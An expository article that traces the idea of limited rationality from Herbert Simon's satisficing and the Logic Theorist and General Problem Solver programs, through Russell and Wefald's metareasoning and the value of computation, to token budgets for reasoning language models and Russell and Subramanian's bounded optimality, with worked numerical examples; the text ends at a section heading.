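# From satisficing to bounded optimality: Simon's heuristic search and Russell's metareasoning agents

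## Satisficing and heuristic search in Simon and Newell's programs

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a preset standard, then taking it without looking for a better one. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American who trained in political science and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, developed the idea in the 1950s for people and firms that cannot compute the best choice. He also helped found artificial intelligence. With Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw, both from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he wrote programs that relied on heuristics, processes that may solve a problem but do not guarantee a solution. From the late 1980s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues asked how much thinking to put into a decision and what the best program for a limited machine would be, questions Simon had mostly left open.

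In the theory Simon wanted to revise, a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each action *a* open to it, the agent lists the outcomes *s* that might follow, puts a utility V(s) on each, weights that by the probability P(s|a) that the action leads there, and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) × V(s)

An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each action, and takes the action with the largest total. Suppose a house seller who cares only about money can have $16,000 today or an even chance of $10,000 or $20,000 tomorrow. The seller sells today, because tomorrow's expected price is $15,000. Leonard Savage derived this rule from axioms about preference in 1954, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) recount in *Simon's bounded rationality*. An agent that always follows the rule, as if computing took no time, has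 perfect rationality.

Choosing the best option is easy when there are only two possible outcomes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what an agent must be able to do in the general case: describe every possible outcome exactly, so that nothing unanticipated can happen; assign each a definite payoff; rank any outcome against any other; and know the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind.

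The vocabulary came a little later. In 1955 Simon wrote only of "satisfactory" payoffs. "Satisfice" seems to first appear in his work in 1956, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, where he argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but generally do not optimise. "Bounded rationality", his name for rational choice by agents with limited information and computing power, first appeared in 1957, according to Giarlotta and Petralia.

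### Satisfactory or not

Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The standard that separates them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then examines actions one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes all fall within that set.

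Satisficing removes most of the work of choosing. The chooser doesn't need probabilities, because an action qualifies only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. Nor does the chooser need a fine scale of value, only the ability to tell whether an outcome is satisfactory. The search can also end as soon as it finds such an action. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a line of play that led to a clearly won position. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and he found that he had to examine fewer than 100. This was one person's rough trial on two positions, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

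Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. He replied that the seller often can't choose between the two, because offers arrive in sequence and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that where extra money brings rapidly diminishing satisfaction, a two-valued payoff (satisfactory or unsatisfactory) may approximate the true one well enough.

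The same method works for goals that have no common unit. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

Simon let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A chooser who keeps failing therefore ends up with a level that some option can meet. The chooser can also keep the level fixed and consider more options. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relies on expanding its options.

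Simon noted that if payoffs and search costs came in the same units, one could calculate the optimal degree of persistence in a search. He rejected this approach because he argued that the organism does not usually know those costs. Russell later adopted it by estimating the value of a computation before running it. He and Devika Subramanian would also criticise satisficing for how little "good enough" specifies.

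Simon said that the 1955 model, as a description of human behaviour, rested on "casual empiricism". He returned to the evidence in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Milton Friedman had argued that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if a theory predicts well, and economists pointed to successful predictions such as downward-sloping demand curves. Simon cited Gary Becker, no critic of the classical theory, for the point that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce downward-sloping demand because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Such curves therefore cannot show whether people maximise or satisfice. Simon thought other data favoured his side. In the classical theory, competitive equilibrium is stable only if a firm's long-run costs rise again at large scale, but in many industries they stay flat or keep falling. This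 is evidence against the classical model of the firm, but much weaker evidence that managers follow the specific rule of 1955.

### Choosing the standard: the house sale

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon asked how someone selling a house could choose the aspiration level itself. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. If one or more offers exceed it, the seller takes the highest; otherwise the seller sets a new price the next day. Simon showed that the best acceptance price for any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day and the seller sets all later prices optimally. If the seller must take whatever is offered on a final day, one can work out the prices backwards from that day.

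Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell on day 3.

- On day 3 the seller takes the only offer, which averages $15,000.
- On day 2 the seller should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half of all offers clear that price, and those average $17,500. Reaching day 2 with the house unsold is worth ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250.
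- On day 1 the acceptance price is therefore $16,250.

The seller lowers the standard as the deadline approaches, despite learning nothing discouraging about the market. This policy brings in an average of $16,953 over the three days.

A seller who sets a fixed minimum of $15,000 for the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less than the optimal seller. One who holds out for $19,000 on both days averages $15,855, barely better than taking the first offer. A fixed standard can therefore do almost as well as the optimal one if it is in the right range, but the satisficing rule alone does not determine where to set it.

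The seller can apply an acceptance price by comparing two numbers, but setting it requires the probability distribution of offers for every remaining day. If offers really ran from $8,000 to $18,000, the correct prices would be $13,000 and $14,250, and a seller still asking $16,250 on day 1 would turn away more than four offers in five. Simon thought real sellers have no such distribution and instead use what he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". In his account, they start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until they get an offer they accept, without calculating any probabilities.

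### The Logic Theorist

In the same year, Simon began to build a program that searched in a similar way. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's survey of Newell's career, *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Simon simulated the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon named it the Logic Theorist, or LT. Its task was to prove theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. These theorems concern whole statements, written *p*, *q* and so on, joined by "not", "or" and "implies".

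A proof is a sequence of lines in which each line is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of lines above it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which step to take. LT mostly worked backwards from the expression it had to prove, and it had four methods.

- **Substitution.** Look for a known theorem that turns into the target when one replaces its variables, or swaps a connective for its definition ("A implies B" means "not-A or B").
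- **Detachment.** To prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and make A the new problem.
- **Forward chaining.** To prove "a implies c", find a known "a implies b" and make "b implies c" the new problem.
- **Backward chaining.** To prove "a implies c", find a known "b implies c" and make "a implies b" the new problem.

An executive routine tried the methods in that order. Only substitution could finish a proof. The other three replaced one problem with another, which LT added to a list of subproblems. It could then try all four methods on each subproblem, and the executive could take simple ones first.

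*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) walks through LT's proof of "p implies p". Substitution fails because no known theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", so proving *p* would be enough, but *p* can't be proved because it stands for any statement, true or false. Forward chaining then finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. That is an axiom, so substitution succeeds and LT stops.

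This is a satisfactory-or-not payoff, in which any valid proof of the target scores 1, regardless of length or elegance, and everything else scores 0. For example, with all the earlier theorems in memory, LT found a one-step proof of theorem 2.12 (p implies not-not-p) in about ten seconds. With only the axioms and theorem 2.03, it took fifteen minutes and needed three steps. It accepted each proof and stopped searching. Unlike Simon's house seller, LT never lowered its standard. It could not accept a partial proof, so when the search went badly it could only add subproblems until it succeeded or gave up.

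Newell, Shaw and Simon reported the main experiment in *Empirical Explorations with the Logic Theory Machine* (1957). They gave LT 52 theorems in the order of the book and let it store each one it proved for later use. It proved 38, 17 of them by substitution alone. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

For comparison, they considered an exhaustive procedure that generates every possible proof in turn and checks whether it ends in the target. This procedure is guaranteed to find any proof that exists eventually, whereas LT had no such guarantee and failed on 14 theorems. But they estimated that the exhaustive procedure would take hundreds of thousands of years. A year later, Newell and colleagues estimated "hundreds or even thousands of years" for theorems that LT proved in minutes. The estimates differ a good deal, but both are too long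 for the guarantee to be of practical use.

Having more theorems to work from did not always help LT. It needed about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because they gave it so many fruitless paths to try. It took about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

### A screen that had to pay for itself

Matching is slow, and each theorem in memory adds another candidate to match. LT therefore ran a faster test first. It described each expression by its number of nesting levels, distinct variables, and places for variables, then tried to match the target only against theorems with the same description. About one theorem in ten passed this test.

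The similarity test could screen out something useful. For example, a single substitution turns "p implies p" into "(q or r) implies (q or r)", yet their descriptions differ. The test also took computing time, and in the 1957 experiments it reduced the total work in some cases and increased it in others. On theorem 2.08 ("p implies p"), where LT had computed the descriptions once and stored them, the program took 3,534 steps with the test and 5,206 without it, a saving of about a third. On theorem 2.45 (if "p or q" is false, then p is false), where LT recomputed the descriptions each time it needed them, it took 26,739 steps with the test and 22,914 without it.

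Whether the test was worth running depended on how memory was arranged, and Newell, Shaw and Simon found out which arrangement favored it by running the program both ways. LT itself had no way to estimate, in the middle of a proof, whether the next comparison was likely to be worth the computation. The concept of the value of computation later made that question precise.

### The General Problem Solver

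LT's methods were specific to logic and seemed unlike what people did. When Newell and Simon recorded students thinking aloud over logic problems, they found that the students chose each step based on how it related to the goal. The next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), used this as its main method. Work on GPS began in 1957, and Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December.

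The method, means-ends analysis, is to find a difference between the present state and the goal, then choose an operation that reduces it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, which a flight reduces. The traveller cannot board a plane yet because they are not at the airport and have no ticket. Each obstacle becomes a smaller problem, which the traveller tackles in the same way.

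GPS organised this with three types of goal. A *transform* goal is to turn object A into object B. GPS compares the two and, if they differ, sets up a *reduce* goal for the most important difference. It then looks in a table of connections, which lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference, and sets up an *apply* goal for one of them. If the operator does not fit the object as it stands, GPS sets up another reduce goal for that mismatch. The differences are ordered from hard to easy, and GPS uses this order to reject subgoals that look no easier than the goals they serve, because without some such check it could keep creating subgoals forever.

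A trace that Newell and Simon published in 1961 shows the machinery at work, and also where it creaks. GPS had to turn

L1: (R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)

into

L0: not-(not-Q and P).

R appears in L1 but not in L0, so GPS generated the subgoal of deleting R. The table listed rule 8, which keeps one half of an "and" expression and discards the other. Keeping the left half gave "R implies not-P", which has no Q, so GPS generated the subgoal of adding Q and rejected it. Keeping the right half lost P, and GPS rejected the subgoal of adding it back.

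GPS next tried rule 7, which merges a repeated term by rewriting "(A or B) and (A or C)" as "A or (B and C)". The rule requires "or" in both halves, where L1 has "implies". Rule 6 converts between the two. GPS applied it to the left half and then the right, producing "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)". Both halves now contained "or", but one began with not-R and the other with R, so rule 7 still did not fit. GPS looked for a way to change the sign of R and found rule 6 again. Applied to the right half, it turned "R or Q" back into "not-R implies Q".

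That restored the expression from one step earlier. GPS did not compare new expressions with old ones at this point, so it again determined that the right half needed an "or" and began to set up the same goal a second time. It stopped only because the goal was no easier than the earlier one, so the check on difficulty happened to break a loop that GPS had not detected.

GPS did better on other problems. At the end of a different trace, on the web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, GPS has reached "(P or Q) and R" and its goal is "(Q or P) and R". It applies the rule that swaps the sides of an "or", finds that the result is identical to the target, and stops at this first success, as LT does.

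GPS separated the problem-solving method from the description of the task, and it went on to solve various problems outside logic. But people had to supply the description: the objects, the operators, the kinds of difference, the table of connections and the order of importance. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among its main weaknesses, since working out which features of a situation matter often takes most of the effort. The method also did not cover everything people did. In puzzles where letters stand for digits, many of the solvers' decisions had little to do with the distance to a goal. Students working on logic sketched a plan without the details and filled them in afterwards, and Newell and Simon had to extend GPS before it could plan that way.

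### Search as a general hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975) generalised from twenty years of such programs to propose the heuristic search hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published the year after they received the Turing Award. The hypothesis is that a system that works with symbols solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. Stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A system with unlimited resources could generate every candidate, but real systems cannot, so their intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next".

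They offered this as an empirical claim, open to refutation. The record they reviewed was mixed: a few programs performed at expert level, more performed at the level of a competent amateur, and results in vision and speech were poor. They acknowledged that the verdict depended on the standard, remarking that "success can be guaranteed by setting aspiration levels low". They allowed that nothing in theory ruled out brute-force search as a route to good chess, but thought it much less promising than it had once seemed. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with a very large amount of search.

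The lecture also divides the question of what to do next into two parts. Means-ends analysis addresses the first, which direction to take from the present position. The second is which of the positions reached so far to continue from. Best-first search continues from the one that appears closest to the goal. It needs a number to rank the positions by, which is how "heuristic" acquired its later, narrower meaning of a numerical estimate of the remaining cost. The best-known method of this family, A*, always expands the node *n* with the lowest value of f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal from there.

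## Metareasoning: deciding which computations are worth their cost

A* expands the position with the lowest estimated path cost, without accounting for the time the expansion takes. A program that has to act in real time needs a rule that accounts for this time. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. Simon had set the idea aside because an organism doesn't usually know the cost of its search. From the 1960s on, other researchers tried to estimate those costs and the benefits of searching.

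The British statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, from type II rationality, which takes those resources into account and is also called metalevel rationality. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces both terms to a paper Good published in 1952. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) places the second term later, after Good's 1968 proposal to take the resources used by computation into account when controlling chess search. It describes a type II agent as one that optimally solves the problem of what to compute before it acts.

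### Horvitz's ventilator decision

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, turned the idea into something a program could calculate. He defined the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the result minus the added cost of getting that improvement. When this value is zero or less, the program should stop computing and act.

His group's main example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Delay risks cardiac arrest if her lungs are failing, but a needless ventilator may lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia. At some probability of failure, p*, the two choices have equal expected utility, and above it the program should recommend the ventilator.

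The program computed the probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, a problem it could split into 144 simpler ones. Each one it solved tightened the upper and lower bounds on the answer. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, to roughly 0.5 and then 0.25.

Suppose that after 72 seconds the bounds on the probability are 0.40 and 0.65. If the threshold p* is 0.3, the program should stop, because further computing will make the probability more exact but can't change the recommendation. If p* is 0.5, another round might change it, so the program has to weigh that chance against the harm of waiting. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the decision could be clear well before the full computation ended.

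### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at Berkeley, built a general theory on the same principle in their book *Do the Right Thing* and their article *Principles of Metareasoning*, both from 1991. They treated a computation as an action. It takes time but otherwise leaves the outside world unchanged, so it can help only by changing which external action the agent chooses. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of the book's third chapter, describes the ideal procedure, in which the agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, then takes the action that looks best.

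The current best action is α and its strongest rival is β, with estimated utilities U(α) and U(β). A computation S will replace the estimate for one action with a new number *x*. The agent doesn't know *x* in advance but has a probability density p(x) for it. The time cost TC(S) is the utility lost because S takes time.

If S re-rates a rival, the choice changes only when *x* comes out above U(α):

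V(S) = ∫ p(x) × (x − U(α)) dx − TC(S), for *x* from U(α) upwards

If S re-rates the current best action, the choice changes only when *x* falls below U(β):

V(S) = ∫ p(x) × (U(β) − x) dx − TC(S), for *x* from U(β) downwards

Suppose an agent rates its best action at 10 and the rival at 8. A computation that uses resources worth 0.5 will re-rate the rival at 14 with probability 0.25, or at 6 with probability 0.75. The agent will switch only if the rival is re-rated at 14, which gains it 14 − 10 = 4. The computation's net value is 0.25 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is worth running. A computation that can only move the rival to 9 or 7 has no benefit, since the agent will choose the same action either way.

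Now suppose the step instead changes the best action's estimated value to 11 with probability 0.8 or to 6 with probability 0.2. A rise to 11 brings no benefit, because the agent was going to take that action anyway. A fall to 6 makes the agent switch to the rival, a gain of 2. The step's net value is 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent should act without taking it.

The value of a computation therefore depends on which other actions are available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent already knows the value of a third. Each uncertain action's two possible values are equally likely, and finding out which is true costs 0.2. If the third action is worth 0, checking the second can't change the agent's choice, because the second is still the best option even at 0.25. Checking the first has a net value of 0.25 − 0.2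 = 0.05. If the third action is worth 1 and the first two are unchanged, checking the second becomes the better step, with a net value of 0.375 − 0.2 = 0.175.

### Where the simplifications fail

To make the formula usable, Russell and Wefald assumed that the cost of time depends only on how long a computation lasts, and that the agent can subtract this cost from the utility of whatever action it takes. This assumption fails in the ventilator case, because delay harms the patient only if she needs treatment. They also assumed that each computation changes the estimate for only one action, and that p(x) can come from statistics on similar past computations.

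The meta-greedy assumption causes the most serious errors, because the agent values each step as if it would act immediately afterward. With the earlier ratings of 10 and 8, suppose each step costs 0.1 and moves the rival's rating up or down by 1.5 with equal chance. One step takes the rival to 9.5 or 6.5, and neither beats 10, so a meta-greedy agent stops without taking it. But if the first step raises the rival to 9.5, a second has an even chance of raising it to 11, so the second step is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4. Taking one step, and a second only if the rival's rating rises, is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1.

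Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the meta-greedy policy chooses to compute, the optimal policy does too, so a meta-greedy agent may stop too early but never too late. They also proved that if the meta-greedy policy would stop now and in every state the agent could later reach, stopping is optimal. In the example, the meta-greedy policy would stop at 8 but continue at 9.5, so this second result doesn't apply.

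On average, an optimal agent runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, but there may be no limit in a particular case. If knowing everything would improve the choice by 2 and each computation costs 0.1, the average is at most 20 computations. To see why a particular case may have no limit, suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with both equally likely. After one simulated success and one simulated failure of the second option, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start. If the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too, because the cost of past simulations is irrelevant. This can happen repeatedly, so the total cost of the simulations can exceed the value of the decision.

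### Othello and sliding tiles

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the formula on the board game Othello. Their program MGSS* built a tree of possible continuations by always expanding the position with the highest estimated value of computation. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect the result. Both programs rated positions with the same function. MGSS* won soundly with significantly fewer expansions, although the paper also showed that the single-step reasoning behind it is "untenable in general".

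MGSS* had to generate every reply to a position before it could use any of them. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 conference paper that went online in 2013, describes its successor, MGSS2, which generates one reply at a time. MGSS2 therefore has to estimate a position's value after seeing only some of the replies. Suppose the opponent's best reply so far leaves the program with 8, and the one unseen reply is equally likely to leave it with 4 or 12. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so the position's expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. When there are many replies, the program often needs to see only a few to get a good estimate, which Russell called a satisficing effect.

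MGSS2 also discards a position when no change in its value could alter the choice of move. For the remaining positions, it estimates the benefit of examining one more reply, subtracts a penalty for the time used, and stops when no further step has a positive net value. Russell set the time penalty so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as alpha-beta, then compared how many nodes (positions in the search tree) each program searched.

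| Alpha-beta's depth | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The 6–2 score is weak evidence by itself, because MGSS2 would do at least that well against an equal opponent about one time in seven. The node counts are much stronger evidence. MGSS2 was competitive with its opponent while searching about a fifth as many nodes at depth 2 and about a sixtieth as many at depth 6.

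Russell and Wefald also applied the theory to puzzles such as the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The program looks for the move with the lowest estimated cost. Prasangsit (1999), in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, summarises how their algorithm, DTA*, chooses what to search. With a suitable heuristic, looking further along a path can raise its estimated cost but never lower it. Searching below a rival move is then pointless, since it cannot make the rival look better. The program should search below the current best move, and it will switch to the rival only if every continuation that now has a lower estimated cost than the rival turns out to have a higher one.

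DTA* starts with the continuation least likely to rise that far. If there are two, with chances of 0.2 and 0.6, and one expansion settles each, starting with the 0.2 takes 1.2 expansions on average, because four times in five the first expansion shows that the program's choice will stand. Starting with the 0.6 takes 1.6 on average.

### Who decides how long to metareason?

Frank's *Rational partial state-graph search* points out that MGSS* did better than alpha-beta for a given number of nodes, but not necessarily for a given amount of computing time. Estimating the value of each expansion takes time too. A third level of reasoning could decide whether the estimate is worth making, but its computations would also need justifying, and so on without end. In his thesis, *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI* (1994), Frank concluded that decision theory gives no guidance on when a limited agent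 should use it.

Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, examined the problem using a 1967 example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. An agent must bet on which of two pairs of five-digit binary numbers has the larger product. It can guess from rough odds or multiply. If a wrong guess loses 10 and the chance of one is 30 per cent, guessing loses 3 on average, so multiplying is worthwhile if the work costs 1. Hacking accepted that this comparison also has a cost, but he expected the cost to shrink at each further level of comparison until the agent could ignore it.

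Tash objected that the rule for comparing guessing with multiplying is more complicated to specify than either of them, and is only one of many rules the agent might have used. Choosing among those rules is harder still, and Tash argued that at some point a designer outside the agent has to settle the matter. Complexity results support this worry. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved that even basic versions of the metareasoning problem are NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

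The usual approach is to solve the metalevel problem only approximately and do most of the work in advance. Horvitz and colleagues proposed measuring how fast the bounds tend to narrow while the computer is idle. Russell took the spread of position values from past Othello statistics and looked up the standard curves in tables. The Logic Theorist's similarity test had benefited from the same kind of preparation. Horvitz and Breese asked in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* what share of an agent's time should go to metareasoning.

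This stops the regress in practice, but Tash's point still holds. The agent follows a rule that someone else chose, and nothing guarantees that the rule is the best one. This matters little to an engineer, because a rule that saves more time than it uses is an improvement even if a better one exists. But the lack of a guarantee is a reason to judge the whole program, including its overhead, as Russell later did with bounded optimality.

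### Choosing which games to simulate

Two decades later, Russell returned to the subject through the game of Go. Successful programs of the time rated moves by playing out many random continuations, and they used a method called UCT to choose which move to simulate next. UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and every bad choice reduces the gambler's winnings. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argued that UCT therefore examines poor-looking moves too rarely, even when a closer look might change the decision. UCT also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

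They proposed a "blinkered" policy that can plan any number of computations ahead, as long as all of them concern the same action. This fixes the failure in the example where the rival needs two rises. In tests with 25 options of unknown quality, the blinkered policy had clearly lower losses than the other policies, counting the cost of sampling. The meta-greedy policy stopped improving because it quickly reached a point where no single computation could change the choice.

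For Go they used a simpler estimate, an upper bound on the value of further simulation, and applied it only to the first move of each line, leaving the rest to UCT. The program could save unused simulations for its next move, so using one now meant giving up whatever it might achieve later in the game. In tests on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting, the modified program did best with 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64 per cent of games against the original UCT engine. Stopping early led to poor moves when the program had far fewer simulations, and the simulations it saved were of little value when it had far more.

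### Language models that pay for their reasoning

Language models now face the same decision about when to stop. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money. In 2024 De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a reward modelled on the value of computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the formula, where *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* the written reasoning:

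R = log P(y|x, z) − log P(y|x) − γ × length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.001, reasoning that lifts the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39 in log probability, which outweighs the penalty for up to 1,386 tokens. Reasoning that lifts it from 0.90 to 0.95 outweighs the penalty for only 54. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

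The reward differs from Russell and Wefald's theory in two ways. It increases when the model becomes more confident in an answer it might have given anyway. It is also logarithmic, so raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, although the first change adds one correct answer in a hundred and the second adds forty.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) instead sets the penalty for longer reasoning by comparing attempts. Its method, Just-Enough Thinking, has a model attempt the same problem several times, takes the shortest correct attempt as the reference, and rewards the other correct attempts less the longer they are. The model thus learns from its own correct attempts how much reasoning a problem needed.

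Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, gave models several problems in a fixed order and one strict token budget for all of them. Tokens saved on one problem can be used on later ones, much like the saved simulations in Go, so a model has to weigh what they would achieve on each. If 900 tokens remain, for example, a model could use them all on a problem it has a 50% chance of solving, or skip it and use 300 on each of three later problems it has an 80% chance of solving. Skipping yields 2.4 correct answers on average, against 0.5.

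In training, the models first learned to predict roughly how much reasoning a problem would take and to decide, before starting, whether to attempt it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good use of the whole budget. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming, and scores improved under tight budgets. The largest gain, in mathematics, was 417 per cent over the best alternative built on the same model. A gain that size means the alternative earned less than a fifth of the available score, so it mainly reflects how badly a model can do without a plan for its budget.

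Models without such training seem to ration tokens poorly. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Fan and colleagues that the number of points each question is worth only weakly affects how reasoning models divide a token budget among questions.

Extra reasoning can also do harm. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes models that reach a correct solution, then think for too long and abandon it. In Russell and Wefald's formula this can't happen on average. The agent switches only when its new estimate favours the switch, so the benefit is never negative before accounting for the time spent. But the formula assumes the new estimates are accurate, and a language model's later judgement may be worse than its earlier one. *MetaCtrl* therefore uses a separate controller to decide whether to continue, reassessing the value of further reasoning as the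 model works.

Better control does not always reduce computation. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly decides what work to do next, using three frontier models on four benchmarks. The agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, while using more of its budget. It often kept improving at budgets where direct control had levelled off.

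## Bounded optimality: finding the best program for a given machine

A metareasoning agent chooses its own computations, but its designer must choose the rule it uses to do so. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) made the designer's choice the main problem. They asked which of the programs a given machine can run would do best in the situations the agent will face. An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal.

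Eric Horvitz had used the term eight years earlier in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), where he defined it as getting the most utility from computation, given assumptions about the problems ahead and the limits on resources. He allowed for several versions, such as finding the best choice from a fixed set of strategies or the agent that does best over a long run of varied problems. He also warned that the idea may not be well defined everywhere, partly because a decision about what to compute can depend on ever higher levels of metareasoning. Because checking for optimality during a decision takes time, he expected designers to do most of the checking beforehand. Russell and Subramanian later gave definitions precise enough to use in proofs.

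### Four standards for a chess program

Russell and Subramanian compared four standards a designer could aim for. Their example is a personal computer playing timed tournament chess against grandmasters.

A perfectly rational program would always make the move with the highest expected score, without taking any time to think. No program on a personal computer can do that. Theorists still use the ideal. For example, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes AIXI, a hypothetical agent that weighs every computable environment and takes no account of its own computation.

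Calculative rationality is easier to program. The computer searches every line of play to the end of the game and eventually returns the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time well before it finishes. Russell and Subramanian thought that much of AI had aimed at this standard and then tried to speed up the results. They suspected, without proof, that such designs are poor starting points for a machine with limited time.

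Under metalevel rationality, which I. J. Good called type II, the program examines whichever positions lead it to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions those are is often harder than choosing a move. Because the program will have to make many decisions, its designer has a reason to settle for an imperfect way of choosing positions that takes little computation. An agent that considers only the present decision has no good reason to do so.

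Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result under tournament conditions. Some program therefore always meets the standard, although Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they could not yet identify it.

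Judging programs instead of actions can change what counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When players who can reason without limit play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that if the players are simple machines with limited memory, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

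They credited Simon with pointing out that real agents have little time to deliberate, and they found satisficing useful for describing such agents. But they complained that it had produced no general framework for designing one. Simon could calculate the best acceptance price for his house seller, but he kept the seller's procedure fixed, and his theory gave a designer no way to tell whether a different procedure would do better. Horvitz had similarly worried in 1987 that simple satisficing methods might fall far short of a more careful analysis, especially when the stakes are high.

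### The definitions

An agent function *f* describes behaviour from the outside by giving an action for every possible history of what the agent has perceived. The action can be to do nothing, for instance while the agent is still thinking. A program *l* produces that behaviour when it runs on an architecture *M*, a machine with limited speed and memory. The same chess program has a different agent function on a slower machine, because some of its moves come after the clock has run out.

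The feasible set, Feasible(*M*), contains every agent function that some program can produce on *M*. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because the program must return the right output at the right moment, whereas computability only requires it to return that output eventually.

The designer also supplies a utility function U, which scores everything that happens in an environment, and a probability p(E) for each environment E the agent might face. The value of a program is its average score:

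V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in E)

A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest value among those its machine can run:

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M)

The program only has to perform well; it doesn't need to contain the utility function or calculate expected utilities. Which program is best also depends on what the designer is free to change. Horvitz points out on his web page *Bounded optimality* that each set of constraints on hardware and software defines its own class of bounded optimality.

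### Three kinds of time pressure

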